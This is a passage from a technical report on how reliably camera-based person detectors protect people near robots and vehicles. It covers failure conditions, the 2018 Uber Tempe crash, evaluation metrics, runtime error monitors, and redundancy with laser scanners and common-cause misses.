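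Khoshkdahan and colleagues counted a leg as bent if the knee flexed by more than 12 degrees, which includes normal walking, and had no separate categories for crouching or lying. Fraunhofer IKS warns that person detection can fail completely when someone is in an unusual posture. Kurzidem and colleagues' detector missed a quarter of the people in a deliberately hard test set, which is consistent with that warning. Crouching and lying matter near machines because people crouch to pick up dropped parts, and someone who has fallen is the least able to get out of the way.

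Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier research in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. Few children enter factory halls, but delivery robots and farm vehicles encounter them.

### Darkness and reflective clothing

Workers near moving machines often wear reflective strips so that drivers can see them, but the strips can make them harder for an automatic braking system to detect. Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested this in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. They drove three 2023 sport utility vehicles at 40 kilometres an hour towards a mannequin crossing the road at night. They varied the street lighting and dressed the mannequin in black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs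 and joints.

The three cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The Subaru Forester hit it once in 53 trials, while the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 hit it in 84% and 88% of theirs. Under street lighting, the Honda slowed for a mannequin in plain black or white, but it never slowed for one with the reflective jacket or the strips. The Mazda slowed for the jacket but not for the strips, under any lighting. The Subaru's one collision also happened when the mannequin was wearing the strips.

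Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected bright strips on black clothing as separate pieces rather than as a human form. Real workwear has its strips on fluorescent fabric, which might keep the outline intact. The American motoring association AAA tested such workwear in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), using a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective strips, of the highest US visibility class. Four cars drove at 40 kilometres an hour towards a crossing dummy, five times in each condition. At night they used low beams and had no street lighting.

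| Car | Collisions avoided at night, ordinary clothing | Collisions avoided at night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

With the dummy in high-visibility clothing, the Honda gave no warning and did not brake in any of the five night runs. By day it avoided the dummy every time, whatever the dummy wore. Five runs is a small sample, and a car that avoids the dummy 40% of the time would fail all five in about one test out of 13. But the institute's Honda, a different model, also stopped responding when the mannequin wore reflective material, so chance is a less likely explanation. The other three cars did as well or better with the workwear, so high-visibility clothing is a problem for particular systems, not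 for camera-based braking in general. Night braking has also improved. None of the four models AAA tested in 2019 avoided the dummy in the dark.

Both studies tested whole braking systems, so their results can't show whether the detector missed a person or the software detected the person but did not command braking. The two failures would need different remedies.

The orchard vehicle in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* has the reverse weakness. Its laser sensor finds people by the bright reflection from their vests, so it can miss them when something covers the strips. A site that relies on reflective clothing has to know which of its sensors the clothing helps. A full protective suit changes a person's outline more than strips do, so a site where people wear such suits should test separately how well its sensors detect them. Sites should also test detection in fog and glare,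 which neither road study covered. Indoors, the equivalents are steam, welding flashes and low sun through an open loading door.

### A new camera or a new site

Developers often start with a detector that somebody else trained on everyday photographs, most taken at about head height. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) ran one such detector on recordings from fixed cameras high above public places. It found 43% of the people in one scene and 26% in another. In a third scene, where the camera looked almost straight down, it found 9% in a trial on six frames. These results came from enlarged pictures. At its default picture size, the detector found almost nobody. Cameras over a robot cell often look down in the same way, and a developer who relied on the detector's published scores would have no warning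 of this. Training on views from above would probably help a great deal.

To work out what the misses would mean for a machine, Taiwo and Ekechi then placed simulated stationary robots on a grid across each scene and checked whether the system would order a stop whenever somebody came within half a metre of one. In the scene with the better detection, it failed to do so in 57% of the dangerous moments, 33% because it had no position for the person and 24% because it had put them in the wrong place.

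A wider safety margin, equal to two standard deviations of the estimated position error, cut the failures from 57% to 38%. It removed most of the failures caused by wrong positions but none of the 33 percentage points caused by missed people, because a margin only adds distance around someone the system has located. Increasing the robot cell's separation distance would have the same limit.

The kiwifruit project had a similar problem with its own vehicle. A network that classified pictures by whether somebody was in the vehicle's path seemed to work on test data but did less well in the field. A different network, which outlined each person in the picture, worked well.

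### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which reconstructed the system's records, the car's radar and lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, and the system reported no faults during the trip. The car was travelling at about 70 kilometres an hour.

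| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no prediction |
| 5.2 | unknown object | nowhere |
| 4.2 | vehicle | nowhere |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | nowhere |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
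| 1.5 | unknown object | nowhere, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not account for people who cross a road away from a crosswalk. Each time the system changed its classification of her, it also discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated her as a stationary object beside the car's path, or as traffic that would stay in the next lane.

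The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake, because Uber had added a one-second delay before any emergency braking. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the human operator was supposed to take over. The operator had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. When the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. In that situation it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to soften the impact, and the car hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

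Deceleration was limited to 7 metres per second squared and could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a full stop from 20 metres per second takes about 42 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The sensors had detected her 3.5 seconds before the car was that close, but the system lacked a stable classification of her and a stable prediction of her path.

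According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, removed the one-second delay, and made the car brake hard even if it can only reduce the speed of impact. Uber replayed the sensor data through the new software and reported that it would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and begun to brake more than 4 seconds before. Uber's simulation covers only the event it had studied most closely, so it shows that the fix works for that case but provides little evidence that it would work in others.

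A robot cell could fail in the same way if its detector sorts objects into people and automated vehicles, and the arm stops only for people. Suppose the detector must report a person in two of three consecutive frames before the arm stops, and it keeps labeling someone pushing a cart as a person once and then as a vehicle twice. The arm would never stop, although the detector found something in every frame. Stopping for everything except objects that the detector has consistently identified as vehicles is safer, but it will cause more false stops.

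### What average scores hide

Developers usually compare detectors by mean average precision. At any confidence threshold, a detector has a recall, the share of people it finds, and a precision, the share of its reports that are correct. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Mean average precision is the average of these areas over all object classes, such as people, cars and bicycles, so good results on cars can offset poor results on people.

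The score also covers many thresholds, while a machine runs at only one. Pedestrian research often uses the log-average miss rate instead, which covers only people but still averages nine settings, from one false detection per 100 pictures to one per picture. Feifel and colleagues found that the curves of different networks were close together in the middle of this range and furthest apart at the ends. A network misses the fewest nearby people at a setting towards one end, which has little weight in the average.

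Distant people also dominate the usual benchmark. Its test set has 1,269 clearly visible people in the background and 348 in the foreground. The standard selection leaves out anyone labelled as less than 65% visible, and in one picture this rule excluded a person standing directly in front of the car. When Feifel and colleagues counted only nearby people, and only ghosts as false detections, the second and last of their four network designs swapped places. The best design stayed first and some of the differences were small, so the standard score still has some use, but it is a poor basis for choosing between the other designs.

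An average can hide a dangerous change. In AAA's results, high-visibility clothing raised the number of avoided collisions across the four cars from 12 to 13 of 20, but the Honda lost its night-time response altogether. UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, an interview with the safety engineer Kaushik Madala, makes the same point about a detector with 95% accuracy. That figure combines every age group and style of clothing, so it doesn't show how the detector performs on a particular group.

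### What a safety case should report

The safety case should give the share of people missed in each condition of the ODD, at the threshold the machine will use. It should also give the number of people tested in each condition, because "no misses" means little if the test included only six crouching people. The rate of false stops at the same threshold should be reported too. A detector that finds fewer people also triggers fewer false stops, as Taiwo and Ekechi observed in their results, so a low rate of false stops can be a sign that the detector is missing people.

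It should also report runs of consecutive misses, since three in a row at the edge of the robot cell's zone mean the system has missed a person entering. Misses clustered in Taiwo and Ekechi's data. In their better scene, approaches to a robot lasted 2.8 samples on average, and the system failed in 57% of samples. If the failures had been independent and all approaches equally long, about 20% of approaches would have passed without a stop. In fact, 45% did. Very short approaches are easier to miss, which explains part of the difference, but people who were hard to detect in one sample were probably still hard to detect in the next.

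The stop function determines whether runs of misses after the first detection matter. If the first detection stops the arm until somebody resets it, later misses have no consequence. If the arm only slows down and speeds up again when the zone seems clear, any run of misses while the person is inside can be dangerous.

The third figure is the number of misses within stopping distance. Feifel and colleagues calculated a distance of 22 metres for a car at 30 kilometres an hour by adding 12 metres of braking on a slippery road, 4 metres for 0.4 seconds of processing, 4 metres between the rear axle and the front of the car, and a 2-metre margin. At 22 metres, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels high in their pictures, so they could select nearby people by their height in pixels. In the robot cell, the people crossing the edge of the zone, 1.44 metres or more from the arm, matter most.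 The figure should not include test pictures of people in the middle of the cell, where they are easier to see.

A safety case should distinguish people the detector never reported from people it put in the wrong place, since a wider margin helps only with the latter. Taiwo and Ekechi also recommend running the stop rule on people's true positions. Any remaining errors must then come from the rule itself.

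### How complete a list of triggering conditions can be

To report misses by condition, developers first need a list of conditions. Abbaspour and colleagues build theirs by working backwards from each hazard through a tree of causes. They match the cause at the end of each branch to a type of scenario and set a target that tests of that scenario must meet. A reviewer can then trace each hazard to its tests, but the tree omits any cause that nobody thought of.

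Some omissions from the list are avoidable. Uber's system was allowed to drive on that road in Tempe by day and night, so a person crossing away from a crosswalk was well inside its ODD. After the collision, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along that stretch in a day, though a nearby event may have raised the numbers. An engineer who watched the road for an afternoon could have added the condition to the list. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks as a contributing factor in the crash. Madala says that engineers tend to assume pedestrians never cross a highway, although about 18% of US pedestrian deaths happen on freeways and highways.

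Other conditions are hard to foresee because people judge difficulty by how well they themselves can see. Reflective strips help human drivers, so few engineers would have listed them as a hazard before they were tested. Under the brightest street lighting in the institute's tests, the Mazda cut its speed by 84% for a mannequin in black but only by about 34% for one in white, which is also the opposite of what a driver would expect.

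Conditions also combine. Five kinds of lighting, six kinds of clothing, five postures, four degrees of concealment and three viewing directions make 1,800 combinations. If entries were spread evenly over them, it would take 15 days of continuous running for each combination to occur once in the robot cell. Madala suggests limiting what a model has to do, because a network that only detects people has fewer combinations to handle than one that also detects vehicles. Owners can also cut the number by fixing the lighting or standardising workwear.

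Developers can never prove that the list is complete, but they can estimate the chance that the next miss will be of a kind not on it. Suppose they have logged 120 misses of 25 kinds, and 6 of those kinds have occurred only once. A statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate puts that chance at about 6 in 120, or 5%. The estimate assumes that the mix of people and conditions stays the same, and it covers only misses that somebody noticed. A miss leaves no trace in the detector's own log, so the count depends on a second sensor or a person reviewing the video.

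Improving detection in one condition can worsen it in another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained a general-purpose detector further on pictures of pedestrians. The penalty for a hidden left ankle fell from 33 to 21 percentage points, but the gap between people seen from the side and people seen from behind grew from 4 to 8 points, and the overall miss rate at the same threshold rose from 20% to 23%. After any retraining, developers therefore have to test every condition on the list again, including those the detector used to handle well.

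## Monitors that judge whether the detector can be trusted

The detector will miss some people in operation no matter how many conditions developers test, and runtime monitors are meant to catch some of those misses. Most monitors compute a score for each picture and raise a flag when the score crosses a threshold. A flag gives the safety controller a reason not to act on a report that the cell is empty, but it doesn't show whether the detector missed someone or where that person is.

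*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they look for: conditions outside the ODD, inputs unlike the training data, or signs that the network has made an error. In the robot cell, the three cases are the blown lamp fuse, the visitor in a wheelchair, and the ordinary worker whom the detector misses.

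### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest monitors compare a measurement, such as a light sensor's reading or a camera's status, with a fixed limit and output yes or no. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety benchmark for humanoid robots, includes a rule that the robot must make a protective stop whenever its camera disconnects.

A monitor can also measure the picture itself. Dario and colleagues tested such a monitor with a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The monitor computed each picture's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are), and flagged values that were rare in the training data. Rules like this are easy to check, but they only respond to the properties someone chose to measure. The monitor flagged every test picture with moderate defocus blur. Moderate frosted-glass blur did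 nearly as much harm, raising the share of pictures with errors from 20% to 39%, but the monitor caught fewer than one in six of those errors. Condensation on a lens cover would be the factory equivalent of frosted-glass blur.

Other monitors use features, the long lists of numbers that a neural network's inner layers compute from a picture. The monitor stores the features of the training pictures and measures how far a new picture's features are from the nearest stored ones. A version that needs less computation draws boxes around the stored features and flags anything outside them. Some of these monitors use only the features of each object the detector has reported, so they have no input when it reports nobody.

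A monitor based on reconstruction error uses an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress the training pictures and rebuild them. The autoencoder rebuilds familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor scores each picture by how much the rebuilt version differs from the original. SMIRK, a demonstration braking system for cars, uses this type of monitor. A person at the far edge of the cell covers few pixels, so they may barely change the score even if they look unusual.

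Uncertainty estimates are based on the detector's own output, and the simplest is its confidence score. Developers can also run several networks on the same picture, or one network several times with random parts switched off, and measure how much the results differ. A disagreement, such as one network detecting a person when the others don't, is a useful warning. However, networks trained on the same pictures may all miss the same person and classify the cell as empty.

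Monitors of consistency over time look for objects that vanish between frames or change class, as the woman in Tempe did in the records of Uber's system. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking software drops the vehicle after 9 missed frames in a row, and 5 more missed frames lead to a crash. Such a monitor would add little to the robot cell if one detection is enough to stop the arm, because a person who is never detected has no track for the monitor to check. It would be more useful on a machine that speeds up again as soon as the zone looks clear.

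### Remaining misses and false alarms

A simple formula gives what a monitor contributes:

remaining miss rate = detector's miss rate × share of misses that go unflagged

Suppose the detector misses 1 in 1,000 entries and the monitor flags 90% of those misses. The stop function still misses 1 in 10,000 entries. At 5 entries an hour, the robot cell would have a dangerous failure every 2,000 hours on average, 500 times more often than its target allows. To meet the limit of 2 missed entries in 10 million with the same detector, the monitor would have to flag 99.98% of the detector's misses.

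A flag also counts only if it arrives in time. The cell allows 0.3 seconds for detection, so a flag that comes half a second after the person crosses the edge counts as an unflagged miss.

Monitors also raise false alarms. At 10 pictures a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary pictures raises 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. The detector in this example misses someone about once every 200 hours, so the monitor raises about 360,000 false alarms for each miss.

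How much this disrupts the work depends on how the alarms are spread. If they were scattered evenly, the arm would never run. If they all came from one unusual object, such as a pallet wrapped in reflective foil, they would stop the arm once in the hour, for three minutes. The designers could require three flagged pictures in a row before stopping the arm, which would cut evenly scattered, independent false alarms to about 4.5 an hour. But the pallet would still stop the arm, and the monitor would have to flag three pictures in a row of a missed person instead of one.

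Researchers usually summarise this trade-off with two numbers. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of bad pictures that the monitor flags against the share of good pictures it flags, as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The second is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of good pictures the monitor flags when the threshold is set so that it flags 95% of the bad ones.

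Neither number is enough to determine whether a monitor is usable in the cell, where even one false alarm in 100,000 pictures means about three halts a shift. AUROC covers false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, but a factory could tolerate only rates very close to 0.

### Why unfamiliar pictures are not the same as missed people

Many monitors learn what the training data looks like and flag whatever is different. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target, because a network can handle some unfamiliar pictures correctly and fail on familiar ones. It is also unclear where "unfamiliar" begins. In their tests, brightening a set of pictures lowered the network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A monitor that treated all of the brightened pictures as unfamiliar would have rejected four correct answers for every wrong one.

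They then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures, which was possible because they already knew which test pictures came from outside the training distribution. They ran the simulation on 27 data sets with two networks that classify small pictures. Even when the unfamiliar pictures showed entirely new kinds of object, which is the easiest case, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It did worse when the pictures were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated. The exact percentages may not carry over to person detectors, but any monitor that only flags unfamiliar pictures will miss errors on familiar ones.

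Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested the same point on people. They ran a widely used detector on 2,693 everyday photographs and labelled a photograph unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. The people it missed were ordinary too. Three standard measures of unfamiliarity, including the distance to the fifth-nearest training picture, were barely better than chance at picking out the unsafe photographs, with AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543.

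The formula can therefore overstate safety after the detector improves. Suppose 90% of the detector's misses in the robot cell are wheelchair users, because the training data has none, and the monitor flags 99% of them. The other 10% are workers who don't use wheelchairs, and the monitor flags 9% of those. Overall it flags 90% of misses, leaving 1 unflagged miss in 10,000 entries. The developers then add pictures of wheelchair users to the training data, and the detector stops missing them. Its miss rate falls from 1 in 1,000 entries to 1 in 10,000, but the monitor flags only 9% of the remaining misses, so the rate of unflagged misses falls only to about 1 in 11,000. A safety case that multiplied the new miss rate by the old unflagged share of 10% would claim 1 in 100,000.

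The share of a detector's misses that a monitor flags depends on both the detector and the monitor, so developers have to measure it again whenever they retrain either one.

### Monitors that learn from the detector's mistakes

The alternative is to train the monitor on the detector's errors. Developers run the finished detector on labelled pictures and mark each one where it missed something. They then train a second, usually much smaller, network to predict those marks from the detector's internal features. Three studies from 2026 measured how well this works.

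Zimmermann and colleagues compare the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Their monitor learns to map the two sets of features close together when the detector has found everyone and far apart when it has missed somebody. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) uses features from several layers of a road-scene detector and learns which layers matter most. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) is for a detector that uses a car's laser sensor. It reduces the detector's inner activity to a few statistics per frame and gives the monitor the statistics from four frames in a row.

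| Study | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Result at a chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | the detector missed a person in the photograph | 0.93 | with 5% of good photographs flagged, the share of people missed in unflagged photographs falls from 36% to 16% |
| Keser and Knoll | the detector missed a vehicle or person in the picture | 0.72 to 0.91 | 3% to 21% of pictures with a miss go unflagged |
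| Yatbaz and colleagues | the detector missed a road user in the area ahead of the car | 0.70 | flags 95% of frames with a miss and 76% of the good frames |

Zimmermann and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence that a monitor can recognise missed people. Their monitor outperformed the unfamiliarity measures partly because it was trained on labelled failures and those measures were not. But a simpler monitor trained on the same labels, using DINO's features alone, cut the share of missed people only to 31%.

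The result is still far from what the robot cell needs. If the monitor performed equally well there, it would flag somewhat more than half of the misses, perhaps considerably more, since it tends to reject the crowded photographs in which misses are most common. If it flagged 57% of them, a detector that misses 1 in 1,000 entries would still leave about 1 in 2,300 unnoticed. The monitor would also flag 5% of good pictures, which is the 1,800 false alarms an hour from the earlier example. In photographs with rain, snow or fog, it reduced the share of missed people only from 34% to 29%. It also has to run DINO on every picture, and Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured the delay. They suggest checking only some of the frames in a video. If the cell checked one frame in three, the monitor would check only one frame of each person before the deadline.

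Keser and Knoll's lowest rate of unflagged bad pictures, 3%, came with their lowest AUROC, 0.72. A monitor can achieve a low rate by flagging many pictures, and they do not report how many good pictures theirs flagged. Their labels also combine vehicles with people, so a monitor could score well by predicting missed vans even if it was poor at predicting missed pedestrians.

Yatbaz and colleagues found that looking at several frames instead of one raised their monitor's AUROC slightly, from 0.686 to 0.704. But to catch 80% of the frames with a miss, the monitor had to flag half of the frames without one, and to catch 99%, it had to flag more than nine in ten. They describe the monitor as a supervisory signal to combine with other evidence, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

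Yatbaz and colleagues also tested the detector's own confidence as a monitor. Its AUROC was 0.436, worse than chance. A missed object may leave no detection to score, and they suspect that frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, which often raises the highest confidence in the frame. A developer who uses low confidence as a warning sign for missed people may be flagging the wrong frames.

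Combining different monitors catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Dario and colleagues ran an ODD check, a picture-quality check and a feature check one after another on their runway pictures. The detector was wrong on 20% of the pictures. Each monitor alone caught about a fifth of those errors. Together they caught about half, but they also rejected 39% of the pictures on which the detector was right.

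### What the machine does when a monitor raises a flag

For a robot arm bolted to the floor, the safest response is a protective stop. Production is lost while the arm stops, the cell is checked, and the arm restarts and gets back up to speed. If each false stop takes two minutes to clear, one an hour reduces production by about 3%. To stay at that level, the monitor could wrongly flag only one picture in 36,000.

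Slowing the machine loses less time per flag than stopping it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* calculates the time lost to safety zones as the number of stops times the time lost per stop, plus the time lost by running below normal speed. The same calculation works for flags. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, the developers replayed recordings of ten motors being made with workers nearby. Slowing and stopping according to the network's estimates added 9% to production time, compared with 23% for a rule that stopped the robot whenever the laser sensor registered anything within 20 centimetres of the table. Some of that difference comes from better recognition of obstacles, not from slowing.

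Slowing the machine protects a person the detector has missed only if a collision at the lower speed is safe. The same developers checked the robot's energy at 70% of normal speed against published limits for different parts of the body. It was within the limits for hands, arms and torso, but 2.7 times the limit for the face. They calculated that the robot would have to slow to about 43% of normal speed to be safe for the face. A heavy industrial arm may have no useful speed at which a collision is harmless, in which case a flag from the monitor has to stop the arm.

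Handing over to a person suits machines that work far from staff. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* describes an autonomous tractor whose obstacle detection outputs a safe speed, and a remote operator has to step in when that speed falls to zero. According to Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit*, one company's tractors stop for unexpected obstructions, such as a coyote or an irrigation pipe, and staff at a remote centre resolve the stoppage. In both cases the machine stops first. In the robot cell, a person can reach the arm 0.9 seconds after crossing the edge, which is too little time for anyone to look at a screen and decide.

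Each handover takes up the operator's attention. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of an autonomous forklift on construction sites, found that about two-thirds of manual interventions came from the collision-avoidance software, which needs a human to clear every possible collision it detects. Warnings caused by people actually in the forklift's path were rare. An operator who clears dozens of harmless warnings may well clear a real one out of habit.

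Flags are also worth keeping when no single one calls for a stop. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends watching for gradual shifts in the data as well as unusual individual inputs, and treats a shift as a possible reason to retrain both the detector and the monitor and to revise the safety case. In the cell, a flag rate that doubles over a month could be a sign of an ageing lamp or new overalls, long before anyone notices that the detector has missed a person.

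### What a proof of the decision logic covers

Software decides how the machine responds to a flag, and developers can prove mathematically that this software follows its rules. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) does this for human-robot collaboration using Lean, a programming language whose proof checker verifies every step. The program assigns one of four risk levels based on the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether a person is present, the operating mode, an emergency signal and a set of limits. "Safe" lets the robot continue, "warning" slows it, "danger" triggers a protective stop and "emergency" triggers an emergency stop.

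Rashid proved three main properties, which hold for every possible input and not only for tested ones:

- the program never chooses an action that the safety policy forbids at that risk level
- the robot continues at full speed only if the risk level is "safe"
- the program always chooses the mildest action that the policy permits.

The proofs apply to the code that runs, so there is no separate model that might differ from the program. They improve on testing because software of this kind often has rare combinations of inputs, such as a high speed together with an emergency signal, that testers never try.

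However, the proofs take the inputs as given, and Rashid places the sensors outside their scope. If the detector misses a person who walks into the zone, the program receives "no person present" as input. If speed and force are normal, it then computes "safe" and lets the robot continue. The program has followed its policy and all three properties hold, even if the arm hits the person. The limits are also inputs, so the proofs don't rule out a stopping distance that is too short. Rashid tested the program on seven made-up situations and has not yet connected it to a physical robot or live sensors.

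A developer could add the monitor's flag as another input and prove that the software always triggers a protective stop when the monitor raises a flag. The proof would not change the formula for remaining misses, because the share of misses that go unflagged depends on the monitor and on the people who walk in. In the robot cell's safety case, the proof would support the sub-claim that the software is sound. The sub-claim that the monitor catches unfamiliar inputs would still need a measured number, as would any claim that it catches ordinary people whom the detector misses.

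## Adding conventional sensors

Most runtime monitors use the same images as the detector, so a person who is barely visible in those images is hard for both to detect. A conventional safety sensor, such as a laser scanner, works on a different principle and may detect some of the people the detector misses. How much it helps depends on which device can stop the machine and whether one can overrule the other.

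Suppose the designers of the robot cell add a laser scanner whose protective field covers the floor around the arm. The detector misses 1 in 1,000 entries and the scanner misses 1 in 10,000. The scanner's misses happen while all its parts are working. Its beams sweep a flat plane at about leg height, and a few people come in without crossing the plane or while something blocks the beams. The limit for the whole stop function is still 2 missed entries in 10 million.

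### Which device can stop the arm

In the most cautious arrangement, the scanner stops the arm and the detector only adjusts the arm's speed. If the detector misses somebody, the arm is still at full speed when they reach the scanner's field, and the scanner then stops it. The safety case therefore doesn't need a miss rate for the detector, provided the field is deep enough for a stop from full speed.

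Making the field smaller saves floor space, but it makes the detector's misses dangerous failures again because the field then relies on the detector to have slowed the arm in time. If the arm needs 0.5 seconds to brake from full speed and 0.25 seconds from half speed, a person covers 0.4 metres less while the slowed arm stops, so designers could make the field 0.4 metres shallower. Anyone the detector misses could then reach the arm a quarter of a second before it stops.

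The scanner also has to meet the cell's limit by itself. If it missed 1 entry in 10,000, it would fail to stop the arm once every 2,000 hours. The site would have to block the ways around the beams, for example with barriers or a second scanner at chest height.

Alternatively, the designers can let either device stop the arm, so that it fails to stop for a person only if both miss them. Nuclear plants use this principle. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, describe protection systems with parallel channels of different design, each of which processes the plant's data separately and can trigger a shutdown. In the robot cell, the detector could miss 1 in 500 of the people whom the scanner misses, and the cell would still meet its limit. However, there would be more false stops, because the arm would still halt for every vehicle in the scanner's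 field and now also for every person the detector reports by mistake.

To avoid this lost production, some factories would like the detector to cancel the scanner's stops. The scanner requests a stop for anything in its field, the detector checks whether the object is a person, and if it finds nobody, the arm keeps running. If an automated vehicle passes the cell four times an hour and each stop takes two minutes to clear, this would save eight minutes of production an hour.

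It also makes the safety of everyone who enters depend on the detector. The arm now fails to stop if the scanner misses a person, or if the scanner detects them and the detector cancels the stop. That happens in about 1.1 of every 1,000 entries, or once every 180 hours. The detector alone would fail once every 200 hours, so adding the scanner in this way makes the cell slightly less safe. Even a perfect scanner would not help, because the detector could still cancel correct stops. The detector must therefore meet the limit of 2 in 10 million by itself, however good the scanner's certificate is.

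The designers can make the task easier by letting the detector cancel a stop only when it positively identifies a vehicle, not whenever it finds no person. The machine then still stops if the detector overlooks a crouching worker. The same limit applies, but to the rarer error of mistaking a person for a vehicle or overlooking someone who walks close beside one. The cancellation should also cover only the patch of floor that the vehicle occupies. If four passes an hour each switched off the whole field for 15 seconds, somebody would walk in unprotected about every 12 hours.

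If the detector works alone, it has to report all but 2 in 10 million people within the 0.3 seconds that the cell allows.

| Arrangement | Entries without a stop | One dangerous failure every | What the detector must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner stops the arm, the detector adjusts speed | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 hours | nothing, if the field allows for full speed |
| Either device stops the arm, with independent misses | 1 in 10 million | 2 million hours | miss at most 1 in 500 of the people the scanner misses |
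| The detector can cancel the scanner's stop | about 1 in 900 | 180 hours | wrongly cancel fewer than 2 in 10 million |
| The detector works alone | 1 in 1,000 | 200 hours | miss fewer than 2 in 10 million |

With these miss rates, only the cell in which either device can stop the arm meets its target, and only if the two devices' misses are independent.

### Common-cause misses

Multiplying the detector's miss rate of 1 in 1,000 by the scanner's 1 in 10,000 gives 1 in 10 million, but this is valid only if the detector is no more likely to miss a person the scanner has missed than to miss anyone else. If the detector instead misses 5% of the entries the scanner misses, both devices miss 5 entries in a million. That is 50 times the multiplied rate and 25 times the cell's limit, and the arm fails to stop once every 40,000 hours.

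An overlap of this size is hard to notice in the records. In a million entries, the detector misses 1,000 people and the scanner misses 100. An engineer reviewing the detector's 1,000 misses would find that the scanner had stopped the arm in 995 of them, and might reasonably conclude that the scanner was an excellent backup.

Hardware engineers already allow for shared failures. Under the method that Ding and colleagues use for their stop function, duplicated parts must score at least 65 points on a checklist of protections against common causes of failure, and engineers still assume that 10% of a part's dangerous failures also affect its duplicate. This assumption adds little risk for contactors and safety controllers because they fail very rarely. The same 10% applied to the scanner's misses would give 1 joint miss in 100,000 entries, 50 times the cell's limit.

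### Why the same entries are hard for both

Software engineers faced this problem long before learned detectors, when some safety systems ran two versions of a program, written by separate teams, to guard against programming errors. In *Modeling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the research on such systems and found clear evidence that two versions are more reliable than one. They found no agreement on how much more reliable, and no justification for assuming that the versions fail independently.

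Eckhardt and Lee explained why with a probability model. Its key idea, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, is that some demands are more difficult than others. Applied to the robot cell, the difficulty θ of an entry is the probability that a detector picked at random, from all those a given development process might produce, would miss it. Two teams that follow the same process separately will both miss that entry with probability θ². Averaged over all entries, this gives:

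P(both miss) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is positive unless every entry is equally difficult. Two detectors from the same kind of process therefore share more misses than they would if their misses were independent, even if the teams never communicate.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who enter the robot cell come from behind a stack of pallets that partly hides them. A detector misses 5% of these people and about 1 in 1,050 of everyone else, or 1 in 1,000 overall. If misses are independent within each group, two such detectors would both miss about 3.4 entries in a million, not the 1 in a million expected if misses were independent overall.

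Littlewood and Miller extended the model to channels that developers build by different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty for each entry:

P(both miss) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

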